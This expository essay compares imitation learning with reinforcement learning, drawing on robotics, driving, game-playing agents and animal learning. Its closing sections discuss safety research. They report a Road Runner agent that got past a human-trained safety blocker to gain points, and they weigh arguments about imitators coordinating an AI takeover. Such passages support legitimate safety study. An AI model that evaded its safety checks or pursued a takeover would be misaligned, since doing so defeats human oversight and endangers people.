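Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, removed the need for a person to judge every attempt. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on images and text, to do two things with each demonstration: copy the action, and predict how many steps remained before the goal. If $d(o,g)$ is the expected number of steps from observation $o$ to goal $g$, the reward for an action is

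$$r = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g)$$

In one task, a robot has to insert a peg into a socket. If the estimated number of steps remaining falls from 40 to 38, the robot gets a reward of 2. If it then drops the peg and the estimate jumps to 60, the reward is -22. An attempt counts as a success when the estimate falls below a very small number. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model makes these estimates, so the scoring doesn't change while the policy practises.

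If every reward counted equally, the intermediate estimates would cancel and a slow success would receive the same total reward as a fast one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, which makes each reward worth 10% less for every step of delay. Making ten steps' worth of progress in one move gives a total reward of 10, while spreading the same progress over ten moves gives about 6.5.

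The reward also keeps the robot close to what the demonstrators could do. Write $V^\mu = -d$ for the value of a situation to the demonstrators, so that a situation from which they would soon finish has a high value. The discounted total from step $t$ to the end of the attempt at step $T$ is then

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{i-t}\,V^\mu(o_{i+1},g) - V^\mu(o_t,g)$$

The last term depends only on where the robot already is, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The sum favours actions that lead through situations the demonstrators handled well. A robot can therefore become faster than the demonstrators without going far from situations they knew.

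The main experiments used robot arms that push coloured blocks around a table in response to instructions. One person could watch all three or four robots, stepping in when a block fell off or when nobody had rearranged the blocks for five minutes. Each experiment ran for about 20 hours. Practice raised the success rate from about 62–63% to 87–88%. It added only about 3% more episodes to the full set of demonstrations.

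Before practice, the robots succeeded about equally often whether they had learned from 20% or 80% of the demonstrations. A little practice then raised their success rate by 25 percentage points. In the simulated version of the task, practice that added 10% to the robot's time raised success from 45% to 75%, while using eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. These figures understate how much human time practice saved, because teleoperation takes one operator per robot.

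One robot policy learned a skill through practice that was not in its demonstrations. The policy had already practised on blocks when the researchers replaced them with an artificial banana, which did not appear in the recordings and spins when pushed in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice with two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

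This kind of practice depended on earlier training on human-made images and text. When the reward came from a network without that training, practice on the simulated table produced little improvement unless there were many demonstrations. In a simulated version of the peg task, the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the researchers supplemented the learned reward with a bonus based on the simulator's own record. Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that the network's estimates may be wrong after failures that never occurred in the demonstrations, and that success can peak and then fall if practice continues.

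### Practising only the difficult part

RECAP retrains a whole VLA, which is slow and expensive. In 2024, a team led by Jianlan Luo introduced a lighter method, HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning), which trained a small policy for each task, such as inserting a memory module into a motherboard. Each policy started with demonstrations, and an operator could take over while the robot practised.

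Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the robot succeeded about twice as often as it did with imitation learning and worked 1.8 times as fast. This implies that imitation alone succeeded about half the time, which is roughly the rate Physical Intelligence considers easy to achieve with demonstrations.

Small policies of this kind lack a VLA's ability to cope with new objects and instructions. To combine the two approaches, Xu and colleagues trained an extra network to compress the VLA's internal description of a scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token", and then froze the VLA. Two small networks learned from the token during practice. The critic estimated how likely an action was to lead to success, and the actor adjusted the movement that the VLA proposed.

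A penalty for departing from the VLA's proposal kept the adjustments small, much as the KL penalty does for a language model. The researchers hid the proposal from the actor during some of the training to stop the actor from simply repeating it. A person judged whether each attempt had succeeded and could take over when the robot got stuck.

The four tasks were fastening a zip tie, driving a tiny screw and inserting two kinds of plug. The VLA could already do the easier parts, such as picking up the screwdriver, so practice concentrated on the last few millimetres. The success rate for inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%, so about one attempt in three still failed. The robot also did the hardest part of each task up to three times as fast as before.

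Plugging in the Ethernet cable provides the clearest evidence that practice added something the demonstrations lacked:

| Controller | Median length of an attempt | Time at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| VLA before practice | 228 steps | 4.6 seconds |
| Person using teleoperation | 146 steps | 2.9 seconds |
| VLA with practice | 66 steps | 1.3 seconds |

The policy trained on demonstrations was at first slower than the people it copied. After practice, half of its attempts were faster than any of the recorded demonstrations, so it can't have learned that speed by choosing the best examples. But teleoperation is an awkward way to handle a cable, so a person using their own hands might still be faster.

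### Turning practice back into examples

A robot's practice attempts can serve as demonstrations for a later model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model trained on human demonstrations, videos of people, and robots' own attempts, including some from RECAP training. Labels on the attempts recorded how fast and how well the robot had worked. With these labels, the model could learn from poor attempts, and engineers could ask it for fast, high-quality work after training.

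In the company's tests, this one model matched the success rates of the separate RECAP models for laundry, espresso and boxes, and was sometimes faster. Those models still had to practise first, but the single model reused their experience, as in distillation, instead of practising each task itself.

The general model also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had collected no laundry demonstrations with them. Its success rate matched that of expert operators using those arms for the first time. The operators averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, so this is a demanding comparison, though they would presumably improve with a few hours on the new arms.

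Some human help can be verbal. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person described each step. Engineers then used the instructions from several sessions to train a higher-level policy that issued the steps itself, without further teleoperation.

Better imitation can also improve reliability without a practice stage. A Physical Intelligence customer that packs online orders reports clear gains in throughput and reliability with each new model from π0 to π0.6. The latest two, π0.5 and π0.6, learned by imitation. The customer's testimonial is on the supplier's website, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it is consistent with the result on easy laundry. A developer may need practice only for the parts of a job where a model well trained by imitation is still too slow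 or fails too often.

### Practising in simulated traffic

Developers of self-driving cars can record human driving at scale and let the policy make its mistakes in simulation. Researchers at Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, tested this combination in the 2022 paper *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was.

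Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding RL reduced failures in the most difficult scenarios by over 38%. It used simple rewards based on collisions and leaving the road. These rewards alone would describe driving poorly, because a car that never moved would rarely be penalized. The recordings supplied the rest, including how to keep up with traffic and when to give way.

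The Waymo researchers trained on both objectives at once instead of finishing the imitation first. The policy kept learning from human drivers while it practised, which discouraged it from finding strange ways to avoid collisions. The 38% is a relative figure from simulation and does not show how safe the policy would be on a road.

Driving models increasingly follow the order used for language models. Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia presented in late 2025, first learned from recorded driving paired with written explanations of the driver's decisions. RL then rewarded it for sound explanations and for movements that agreed with them. Some other driving policies learn by self-play in simulation, without human recordings.

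## Can a system do without human examples?

Driving policies that learn by self-play, without recordings of people, and several game programs that became superhuman after starting with random moves seem to contradict the case for learning from people first. Some prominent reinforcement learning researchers expect AI in general to learn without human examples too. They think these examples help a system early on but limit it later, so developers should let it learn from its own experience from the start.

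### The case for starting with experience

The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human skills to a competent level, but doubt that it can go much further, because new theorems and inventions aren't in any record of what people have done. They also think developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. Experience doesn't run out this way, and it becomes more informative as the system improves.

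Silver and Sutton want a system to learn from one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, and to use sensors and machines as well as text. It would plan by predicting the effects of its actions, and it would not have to reason in human language. Its rewards would come from measured consequences. For example, a person who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only recipes that already look good to them, while a person who eats the cake can report how it turned out. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on results "grounded", and argue that a system trained only on judgments made beforehand can't discover anything its judges underrate.

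Users would still direct the system. If someone asked for help with fitness, a network might build a reward from their heart rate, sleep and step count, then adjust it when they said they were dissatisfied. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody yet knows how to make such rewards safe.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that achieved a medal-standard score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This shows how far practice can extend a fairly small set of examples, but AlphaProof still learned from people first.

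Sutton takes a stronger position than the joint essay. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person did in a situation, not what happened next. A prior is a starting belief that evidence can correct, so it has to be a belief about something. Sutton argued that predicting text has no goal, so there is no right thing to say and nothing for a prior to be a belief about.

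Sutton also argues from history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that over 70 years of AI research, methods built on human expertise kept losing to search and learning, which can use far more computing. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Sutton wrote that human knowledge and computing need not conflict but tend to in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other. In the interview he agreed that a developer could start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but said this had always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked into the first approach.

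That is largely a claim about researchers' habits. Language models don't fit it well because, as Sutton acknowledged, they use huge amounts of both computing and human knowledge.

Sutton also sees copying trained systems as a more efficient substitute for human teachers. Every child has to learn about the world from scratch, but a digital system could do it once, and developers could copy it as the starting point for the next one. He thinks this would matter much more than learning from people. Only the first system would have to start from nothing, because later ones would start from a machine's knowledge, as they do in distillation.

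### Two companies and two kinds of experience

Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is among the investors. In the venture firm Sequoia's announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the company's planned "superlearner" with the words "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope the superlearner will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them.

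Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient", so his plan needs new algorithms as well as a new source of data. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, proposes a system in which every component learns continually, including the world model it uses for planning.

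The two companies seem to disagree about simulation. Huang and Lin describe the superlearner as learning "in a world built to teach it". Oak Lab's founders hold what they call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations. If the hypothesis is right, no simulated world would be enough. Both companies have announced aims but no results yet, so the evidence has to come from older systems.

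### Patel's reply

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel denies that imitation is a dead end, although he thinks a method needing no initial knowledge will probably outperform every earlier AI one day. RL has produced models that win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications, but he argues that it could not have done so from scratch, because the models first had to get some answers right. He repeats OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. The supply is limited, but people couldn't have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

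When Patel raised the gold medal in the interview, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. A system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, but it has to learn about the physical world from what happens there. This distinction limits how far Patel's example applies, but it doesn't show that a model trained on human text would be a bad starting point for learning about the world.

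Patel also describes imitation as RL with a very short horizon, in which each attempt lasts one token. But as Sutton pointed out, a model's predictions don't affect the text it trains on, so the model gets no practice dealing with its own mistakes.

Patel and Sutton mainly disagree about how to reach a self-teaching system. Patel expects human data to get developers there sooner, while Sutton expects it to distract them. Games offer the best test because developers have trained game-playing programs both with and without human examples.

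### Go, where human games became a handicap

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned from people first. DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning through self-play to produce a second network, which beat the first in more than 80% of games.

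During a match AlphaGo also searched ahead, using a network to suggest which moves to examine. The search worked better with suggestions from the first network, trained on human games, although that network was a weaker player than the RL one. DeepMind attributed this to people choosing a varied range of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random moves and the rules of the game. At each position, its search examined possible continuations and gave each move $a$ a probability $\pi(a)$ that depended on how often the search had explored it. After each game against itself, training reduced

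$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small charge for large weights. Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), $v$ is the result that the network predicted, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move before searching. Suppose the network gives a move 10%, but the search finds that it leads to strong positions and gives it 70%. Training raises the network's probability towards 70%, and the next search starts from better suggestions.

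The second part of this formula is behaviour cloning, with demonstrations that come from the program's own search. AlphaGo Zero could produce them because it had the exact rules of Go, so it could look ahead and find moves better than its first guess. A robot that can't predict how a shirt will crumple can't produce demonstrations this way.

After about three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. Znews' Vietnamese article *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây* reports that AlphaGo Zero reached the level of AlphaGo Master, a later and much stronger version, after 21 days and surpassed every earlier version after 40. The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Its 89–11 win over Master is a fairer comparison, because Master used the same design and much the same learning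 method but started from human games and received some hand-designed inputs.

DeepMind also ran a more direct test, training a network of the same design on human games alone. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one. It also played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Predicting human moves is a different task from choosing good ones. If professionals play the best move 40% of the time and a slightly inferior one 60% of the time, a program that always plays the best move will predict theirs only 40% of the time.

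These results support Sutton's view about final performance. They are also consistent with Patel's observation that AlphaGo was already superhuman. The human-trained network's early lead shows that examples help a developer who can't run days of self-play on specialised hardware.

### StarCraft, where random play was not enough

Silver and Sutton include StarCraft II, a game about building and commanding armies, in a list of games that RL mastered through self-play. Like Go, it has an exact program to practise in and a clear winner. But DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) began by learning to imitate human play from about 971,000 recorded games. It ranked above 84% of human players after this imitation stage and above 99.8% after RL.

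A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from. AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, could see only part of the map, and took thousands of steps per game. Exploration is even harder when opponents are also learning. An early attack with a few basic units will beat a beginner who is clumsily trying to build an advanced army. Beginners who play each other may therefore give up on advanced armies before they are good enough to benefit from them.

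DeepMind kept using the human games throughout practice. A KL penalty kept AlphaStar's policy close to the one it had learned by copying those games, and some practice games rewarded it for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player. DeepMind also set up a league of opponents, some of which specialised in finding weaknesses. Kahn reports that three of the people who joined Ineffable Intelligence in 2026 had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

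OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, shows that learning a game of similar complexity doesn't strictly require recordings of people. It learned by self-play, but OpenAI still supplied human knowledge through partial rewards for things like collecting gold and gaining experience, and through fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy.

### Diplomacy, where skill depends on the other players

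In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They move at the same time, and nobody can make much progress without cooperating. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they show their intentions through their moves, for instance by supporting a neighbour's army.

Self-play has a strong theoretical justification in two-player games where the players' interests are opposed. If training reaches an equilibrium, the resulting strategy will not lose on average to any opponent, even one it did not encounter in training. There is no such guarantee in a game with seven players who have to cooperate.

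Suppose cars in a simulation must choose which side of the road to drive on. Through self-play, the cars will all settle on the same side and pass each other safely, but half the time it will be the wrong side for a given country. If a game has ten independent conventions like this, a population trained by self-play has one chance in 1,024 of matching all the human ones. It would still score perfectly against its own copies, so the developers would see no sign of a problem.

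*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned to play Diplomacy without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, however, its strategy was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human games, and the team concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play.

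The following year some of the same researchers built Diplodocus, which combines self-play with a network that imitates people. In a simplified form, its probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would choose it, $Q(a)$ is its expected score, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the agent keeps to human play. Suppose people choose three moves 80%, 19% and 1% of the time, and the expected scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent chooses them 35%, 62% and 3% of the time. It prefers the second move to the first because it scores better. It prefers the second to the third, although their scores are equal, because people play it much more often and will understand it.

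In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, also from 2022, added negotiation in English, using a language model and records of human games. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average. Diplomacy programs need to know human habits, whereas Go programs did better to outgrow them.

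### Driving without a human driver to copy

Driving also depends on conventions, so it is surprising that researchers at Apple succeeded in training a driving policy entirely by self-play in their simulator, GIGAFLOW (2025). The policy trained over 1.6 billion kilometres, which would take a person driving 15,000 kilometres a year over 100,000 years. One machine with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving in an hour.

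A driving policy trained without any human data beat earlier systems on three benchmarks, which included scenarios recorded in real traffic among human drivers. In the researchers' own simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

One likely reason is that people have already written down most of the conventions of the road. The policy's map gives the direction of each lane, and the reward penalises collisions, running red lights and leaving the lane. Diplomacy players have no such written rules for judging whether a neighbour can be trusted. The researchers also varied the vehicles and the rewards, making some simulated drivers more aggressive than others, so a policy trained among them can't rely on everyone driving as it does.

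The tests leave some doubt about how well the policy would drive on a real road. It received the exact positions of nearby vehicles instead of having to find them in camera images. In benchmarks of this kind, the other cars usually repeat recorded movements or follow simple rules, so their behavior doesn't show how a human driver would react to a machine that hesitates or cuts in.

### When examples are dispensable

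| System | Place to practise | Reward | Human conventions | Human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Exact rules | Win or loss | Irrelevant | None |
| AlphaStar | Exact game | Win or loss, plus rewards for following human games | Mostly irrelevant | About 971,000 games |
| DORA, full Diplomacy | Exact rules | Game score | Essential | None, and it fitted badly with human-like players |
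| Diplodocus | Exact rules | Game score | Essential | Used throughout |
| GIGAFLOW | Fast simulator | Several terms written by engineers | Mostly written down | None |

The systems that did well without human examples had a clear reward and an accurate practice environment that was easy to run. They also needed no human conventions beyond those that engineers could write down. AlphaStar had all these advantages and still used human games, because practice also needs some early successes to build on. Search and evenly matched opponents provided these successes in Go, as partial rewards did in Dota.

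Language most clearly fails the test on conventions. Suppose two agents have 1,000 things to talk about and 1,000 words. There are about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ ways to match each word to a different thing, and all work equally well between the two agents. Self-play might produce a good language, but nothing would favor English. DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoided this problem only because its base model had learned from human text.

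Much office work lacks the other conditions too. For an assistant that writes to tenants about a rent increase, no simulator can accurately predict each tenant's reaction, and a real trial takes weeks and affects somebody's home. The reward is also hard to define, since a letter may get the rent paid by misleading the tenant. Programming is closer to Go because a computer can run and test the code, though tests cover only part of what a customer wants.

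Silver and Sutton concede that earlier self-play agents never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended reality, and that human data gave language models their breadth. They think that agents able to operate computers and learn from measured outcomes can now make that move. They also note that experience can include people. In their example, a dog learns entirely from experience, much of it involving humans.

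A machine might learn English that way, but it could practice only at the speed of human conversation and would take up people's time. Developers could speed this up by using a language model to simulate the people, but that model would itself have learned from human examples.

### Do animals learn by copying?

Sutton supports his case with biology. He told Patel that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation", only prediction and trial and error. His examples were infants, who wave their arms and move their eyes without being shown how, and squirrels, which learn without schooling. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that hunting a seal in the Arctic and preparing it safely takes many steps that no individual could work out alone, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying "a small thing on top" of trial and error.

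Part of the disagreement is about which abilities matter. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that Patel was thinking of science and engineering and Sutton of infants, and that this became clear only late in their conversation.

Psychologists also use "imitation" more narrowly than AI researchers do. For them, imitation means copying another's movements, while emulation means working out one's own way to reach the same result. Sutton is closer to the truth under this narrow definition, since clear cases in other animals are uncommon. But animals do learn a great deal from one another. In an experiment by Aplin and colleagues (2015), a few trained great tits introduced a way of opening a puzzle box to wild groups. Most birds that learned to open the box used the method introduced in their group, although another worked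 equally well.

The way songbirds learn to sing resembles the two-stage sequence in AI. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until his own resembles it. Males that never hear an adult sing develop abnormal songs. The adult provides the target but can't show the young bird how to move the muscles of its vocal organ, so the bird has to learn the movements by trial and error. Sutton said that infants, similarly, may want to make the sounds they hear, but nobody gives them examples of the movements.

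Animals that learn without a teacher start with abilities they inherited. A foal can stand within a few hours of birth, which leaves little time for trial and error. Evolution supplied its starting policy over millions of generations. A neural network with random weights has no such inheritance, so the squirrel's ability to learn alone is little evidence about whether the network could do without examples. Nor does people's reliance on imitation show that a network needs it, since people rely on imitation to learn Go and AlphaGo Zero did not.

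### Why copying works, and when it stops working

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell and colleagues, 2010) compared copying with individual learning in a computer tournament. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for simulated creatures that could choose among 100 behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round a creature could try a new behaviour at random, observe what others were doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Creatures with higher payoffs had more offspring.

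The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observation and gave less weight to older information. Copying did well because the creatures being observed usually used the best behaviour they knew. For example, suppose payoffs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so a behaviour tried at random is worth 1 on average. If each demonstrator knows five behaviours and uses the best, a copied one is worth $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15$, or about 2.3, on average.

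The tournament was a simulation, so this reasoning applies to machines wherever demonstrators choose their best behaviour to show. Experts who record a task for a robot probably do this. Material on the web is less carefully selected, because people also publish their mistakes.

Copying can't be the only way a population learns. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed why in a 1988 model. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1, and learning it alone always succeeds but costs 0.2. Copying a random member of the previous generation is free. With probability $u$, the environment changes between generations and makes all old behaviour worthless. If a share $q$ of the population copies, a copier's long-run chance $s$ of having the right behaviour satisfies

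$$s = (1-u)\big[(1-q) + qs\big], \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{(1-u)(1-q)}{1-q(1-u)}$$

With $u = 0.1$, a rare copier gets 0.9 on average and a creature that learns alone gets 0.8, so copying spreads. When 90% of the population copies, copiers get only 0.47, because many copy other copiers whose information is out of date. Copying stops spreading when about 56% copy. Both strategies then average 0.8, the same as if nobody copied.

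A different strategy avoids this result. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) studied "critical" social learners, which copy first and learn alone only if the copied behaviour doesn't work. If the whole population does this and testing a behaviour doesn't lower the payoff, copying succeeds 90% of the time, and the remaining learners find the answer alone, which reduces their payoff from 1 to 0.8. The average payoff is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$, higher than either pure strategy achieved. Most AI developers use this order, and the result supports it where a learner can tell that its copy has failed. By the same reasoning, AI models that learned only from other models' outputs would resemble a population of pure copiers, with nobody checking whether the answers still held.

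Children often copy steps even when they could see that the steps are unnecessary. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward from a puzzle box, and included useless actions with a stick. When the box was transparent, so the actions could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, but the children usually copied them. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children kept copying needless steps even after being trained to spot them and told to avoid them.

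Researchers disagree about why the children copied the needless steps. The children may have thought every deliberate action by an adult was part of how the box works, or they may have seen the steps as the proper way to do it. A cloned policy also reproduces needless steps, but for the simpler reason that its training objective scores every action alike. The experiments therefore can't show that a machine copies the way a child does.

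They do illustrate a problem that both kinds of learner face. A step that looks useless may be useless, or it may have a purpose the learner can't see, like a stage in preparing food that removes a slow poison. RL would remove the pointless use of the stick once a faster method earned the same reward, but it would also remove the stage that makes the food safe if the reward came as soon as the meal was ready.

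## Is a system that imitates people safe?

A robot that drops a protective step because nothing rewarded that step can cause accidents while it is learning a skill, or do harm once it is trained. Copying people affects these two risks differently. The second risk includes harm that a system might do if it became far more capable than today's systems.

### Learning without having the accident first

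An RL agent that starts with no knowledge usually learns that an action is harmful by taking it and receiving a bad reward. An agent that starts by copying demonstrations has fewer accidents because it needs fewer attempts to learn the task, and a smaller share of those attempts go wrong, since people seldom do dangerous things while demonstrating. Suppose a robot that starts with random movements needs 10,000 attempts and breaks a cup in 5% of them, while one that has copied a person needs 500 attempts and breaks a cup in 0.5%. The first robot breaks 500 cups and the second breaks two or three.

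A robot that imitates a person still has no information about which actions are dangerous. If the operator never touches a hot iron with the gripper, the recordings don't show what would happen. When the robot begins to practise, random variation in its actions may lead it to touch the iron. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) therefore considers imitation a much safer start than random behaviour, but not a sufficient one. Any difference between the robot's behaviour and the person's can lead to an unsafe action, and later RL can introduce new unsafe actions.

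Their answer was the method that Evans, one of the team, described in his talk. A person watches a slowed-down Atari game, blocks the agent's catastrophic actions and replaces each with a safe one, and the agent also receives a penalty. A network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, then takes over. The researchers set it to block any action it rates as even slightly likely to be catastrophic, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless interruption.

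Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and reduced the death rate in Road Runner from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

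In a comparison, an agent that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but was not blocked never stopped causing them. Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses older lessons as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer sees examples of the penalty for entering it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its most probable action. An agent that keeps learning may therefore still need a guard after it has learned to avoid catastrophes.

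The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by getting past the Blocker. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The screen at that point looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been. Because the Blocker was trained to imitate a person, it was least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and RL led the agent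 into those situations.

Human time is the main obstacle to using the method more widely. Oversight takes far longer when the agent is careful, as the Pong figures showed, or when catastrophes are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching this would take at least a year. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years without a break. The researchers suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, and calling the person back only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar area.

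The experiments also used only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Many real accidents become unavoidable earlier, such as when a car enters a bend too fast to stay on the road.

Demonstrations can teach a system what to do in unsafe situations as well as give it a starting policy. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a network detects unsafe situations and hands control to a policy that has copied a person. In most later robotics methods, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), operators still generally have to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction. One method, RLIF, treats the moment of takeover as a negative reward, so the correction doesn't have to be good. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second agent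 that learns alongside the robot's policy, with human takeover as a fallback.

All these methods rely on somebody recognising the danger. *Learning with catastrophes* describes a learner whose goal is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, and assumes an "oracle" that can tell which decisions are catastrophic. A person can be the oracle for a weak system, but a powerful system might take a disastrous action that looks harmless to the person watching, so nobody would block it. The safety of powerful systems therefore depends more on what they learned in training.

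### Would a good imitation of a person ever kill everyone?

Michael Cohen, who helped design the imitator that asks for help when unsure, has argued with Marcus Hutter that imitation is a safe thing to aim for in one important respect. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*, claim that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument is short:

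1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

The conclusion covers only extinction. A faithful copy of a careless driver will still crash, and a copy of a swindler will still cheat people. Some people would also seize power if they could, and nobody knows how most people would behave with unlimited power, because nobody has had it. A dictatorship that kept its subjects alive would be consistent with the second premise. The argument also concerns a copy of only one person. A million fast copies working together would be in a situation that no person has been in, so the demonstrations would provide little guidance on how they should behave.

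The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and whether that premise is true depends on what "well" means. Suppose an imitator matches a person exactly, except that at one step in a thousand it does something random. Its average prediction loss rises by only about 0.001, so an ordinary test would hardly detect the difference. But random slips are very unlikely to produce a takeover. If a takeover required 100 unusual actions in a row, the chance of that many random slips in succession would be $0.001^{100}$, or one in $10^{300}$, and the actions would also have to form a sensible plan.

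A more worrying system would imitate perfectly, and so have a perfect training loss, until it met an opportunity that never came up in training. The case for safety therefore depends on the system imitating well in situations missing from the demonstrations, where neither training nor a held-out test can check it. For a takeover to result, something inside the system would also have to coordinate its departures from human behavior. Most of the counterarguments that Cohen and Hutter discuss concern how such a coordinator could arise.

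Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments, which they restate in their own words. According to the Attention Director Argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a good predictor must decide what to think about, and the part that decides would gain from first taking over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part never observes its choices affecting anything outside the computation. The simplest model of its actions ends when the prediction is finished, so it has no reason to plan beyond that point.

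Christiano's (2016) Cartesian Demon Argument is that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert a well-timed "mistake" to further their own interests. This is one way the harmful candidate models that Christiano and Cohen argued about on the forum could arise. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model that produces the same data without the intelligent beings is simpler, so a predictor would give it more weight.

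The Character Destiny Argument comes from a story by Gwern Branwen (2022), in which a text imitator infers that it is writing about an AI that conquers the world, and continues the story. The reply is that a human author can describe a conquest but doesn't know how to carry one out, so an imitation of the author wouldn't contain a working plan. Christiano considers his argument possible rather than likely, and Branwen considers his scenario only plausible enough to discuss.

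#### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

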